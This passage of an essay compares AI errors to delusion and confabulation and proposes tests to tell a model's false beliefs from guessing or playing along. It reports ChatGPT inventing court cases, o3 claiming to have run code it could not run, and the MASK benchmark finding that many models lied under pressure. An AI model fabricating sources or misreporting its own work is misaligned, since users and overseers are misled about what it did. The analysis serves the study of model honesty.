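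But the model's error was easier to excuse than most patients' delusions. People do test chatbots with made-up scenarios, and a model that can't search can't check an article that a user pastes in. McKay's point about prior odds applies here, since an impostor is extremely improbable and a fake article isn't. Search results are harder for a user to fake, and the model rightly changed its answer after seeing them, at least in Karpathy's conversation. Its continued doubts in February 2026, when it had search results, are harder to excuse.

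A comment on the Google DeepMind post describes something closer to a delusion of persecution. Gemini 2.5 Pro, an older model, was working in AI Village, a project that gives AI agents open-ended tasks. According to the comment, it had become increasingly conspiratorial and wrote of "irrefutable proof of a hostile, intelligent adversary operating through the system". The comment doesn't report what caused this or whether anyone tried to talk the model out of it. The case would be worth studying because an agent that works for a long time has more chances to act on a false claim than a chatbot answering a question.

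The court decisions and o3's code are more like clinical confabulation. The amnesic patient who describes a day at the office may be recalling a real day from the wrong year, and ChatGPT put a real case name in the wrong court and year. Like FD, the stroke patient who couldn't move her left arm but told Ramachandran that she could clap, o3 claimed to do something it had no means of doing. But FD could presumably clap before her stroke, whereas o3 had never owned a laptop and its claim came from what people can do.

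The repeated wrong answer resembles neither condition very closely, since a model that has learned a common mistake is merely misinformed.

The accounts therefore agree more than one might expect. None of them requires ChatGPT to have had a lasting belief that *Varghese* was a real case, and both Bortolotti and Noordhof can say that Gemini believed it was 2024 before it searched. They disagree mainly about Gemini after it received the search results, much as they disagree about patients who say one thing and do another.

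### Tests that could change a verdict

For each case there is at least one simple test that might change the verdict.

To test whether the model was guessing when it cited the court decisions, one could ask it in several new conversations who sued China Southern Airlines in *Varghese*. Web search would have to be off, because the case is now famous. Different names each time would confirm that the model was guessing. If it always named Anish Varghese, the false case would be in the weights, and Noordhof might have to count it as a belief.

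One could ask o3, in a neutral setting, whether it can run code in the current conversation. If it answers no, its claim to have run some conflicts with what it otherwise says about itself, and acceptance or role play describes the claim better than false belief does. If it answers yes, it may have a false belief about its own abilities. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) uses a related idea on a large scale, measuring the accuracy of a model's beliefs separately from its honesty in reporting them. Larger models had more accurate beliefs but were no more honest. Many leading models lied under pressure, so a false statement made under pressure is poor evidence of a false belief.

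Testing Gemini requires a task in which the date matters but nobody mentions it. Suppose a user gives it search results from 2026 and asks it to sort a list of passports into valid and expired. If it lists a passport that expired in 2025 as valid, the false date is still guiding its actions, and its correct answers to direct questions look like playing along. If it sorts every passport correctly over many such tasks, Noordhof should say that it believes the true date, whatever its reasoning contains.

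For the repeated wrong answer, a researcher could offer the model one of Smolin and Wilder's bets on Leeds, or ask it to judge its own answer, as others did with the censored models.

### What to do about each kind of error

In practice, the stability of an error usually matters most. Asking again can catch an unstable error, but the model will repeat a stable one, and correcting it takes outside evidence or retraining.

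When Schwartz asked ChatGPT about "the other cases you provided", he was apparently continuing the conversation in which it had invented them. The invented cases were still in the context, so a reply that they were real was consistent with the earlier text. A better check would have been to ask for the cases in several new conversations and see whether the same ones came back.

The result also depends on which question is asked. o3 might say every time that it had run the code, because claiming to have done the work is a habit, but give different numbers each time. Someone who repeats only the question "Did you run it?" could conclude that the claim is reliable. Comparing the numbers or checking the record of the model's tool use would show that it is not.

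Outside evidence works for both kinds of error and often takes little effort to get. Schwartz had looked up *Varghese* and failed to find it. He told the court he couldn't imagine the chatbot had made it up, and thought the case might be unpublished or hard to access. Outside evidence is less reliable when the model generates reasons to doubt it, as Gemini did. Users then have to check that the evidence has changed the model's work and not just its answer.

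Retraining can remove a stable error for everyone, but deleting the bad examples may not be enough. Prompts that mentioned dates made up only about 5 to 10 per cent of the Google DeepMind team's training set. When the team replaced Gemini's answers to those prompts with Olmo's, the model stopped being confused about dates. Removing the prompts instead changed almost nothing. The team suggests that the confusion is consistent enough with the rest of Gemini's answers for the model to pick it up anyway. If so, developers need to show a model how to handle a surprising date.

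More evidence won't help much if a model already represents the truth but has learned to say something else. Asking the model to classify its own answers did work for the censored topics, but it wouldn't have helped Schwartz, who asked ChatGPT much the same question about *Varghese* and got the wrong answer.
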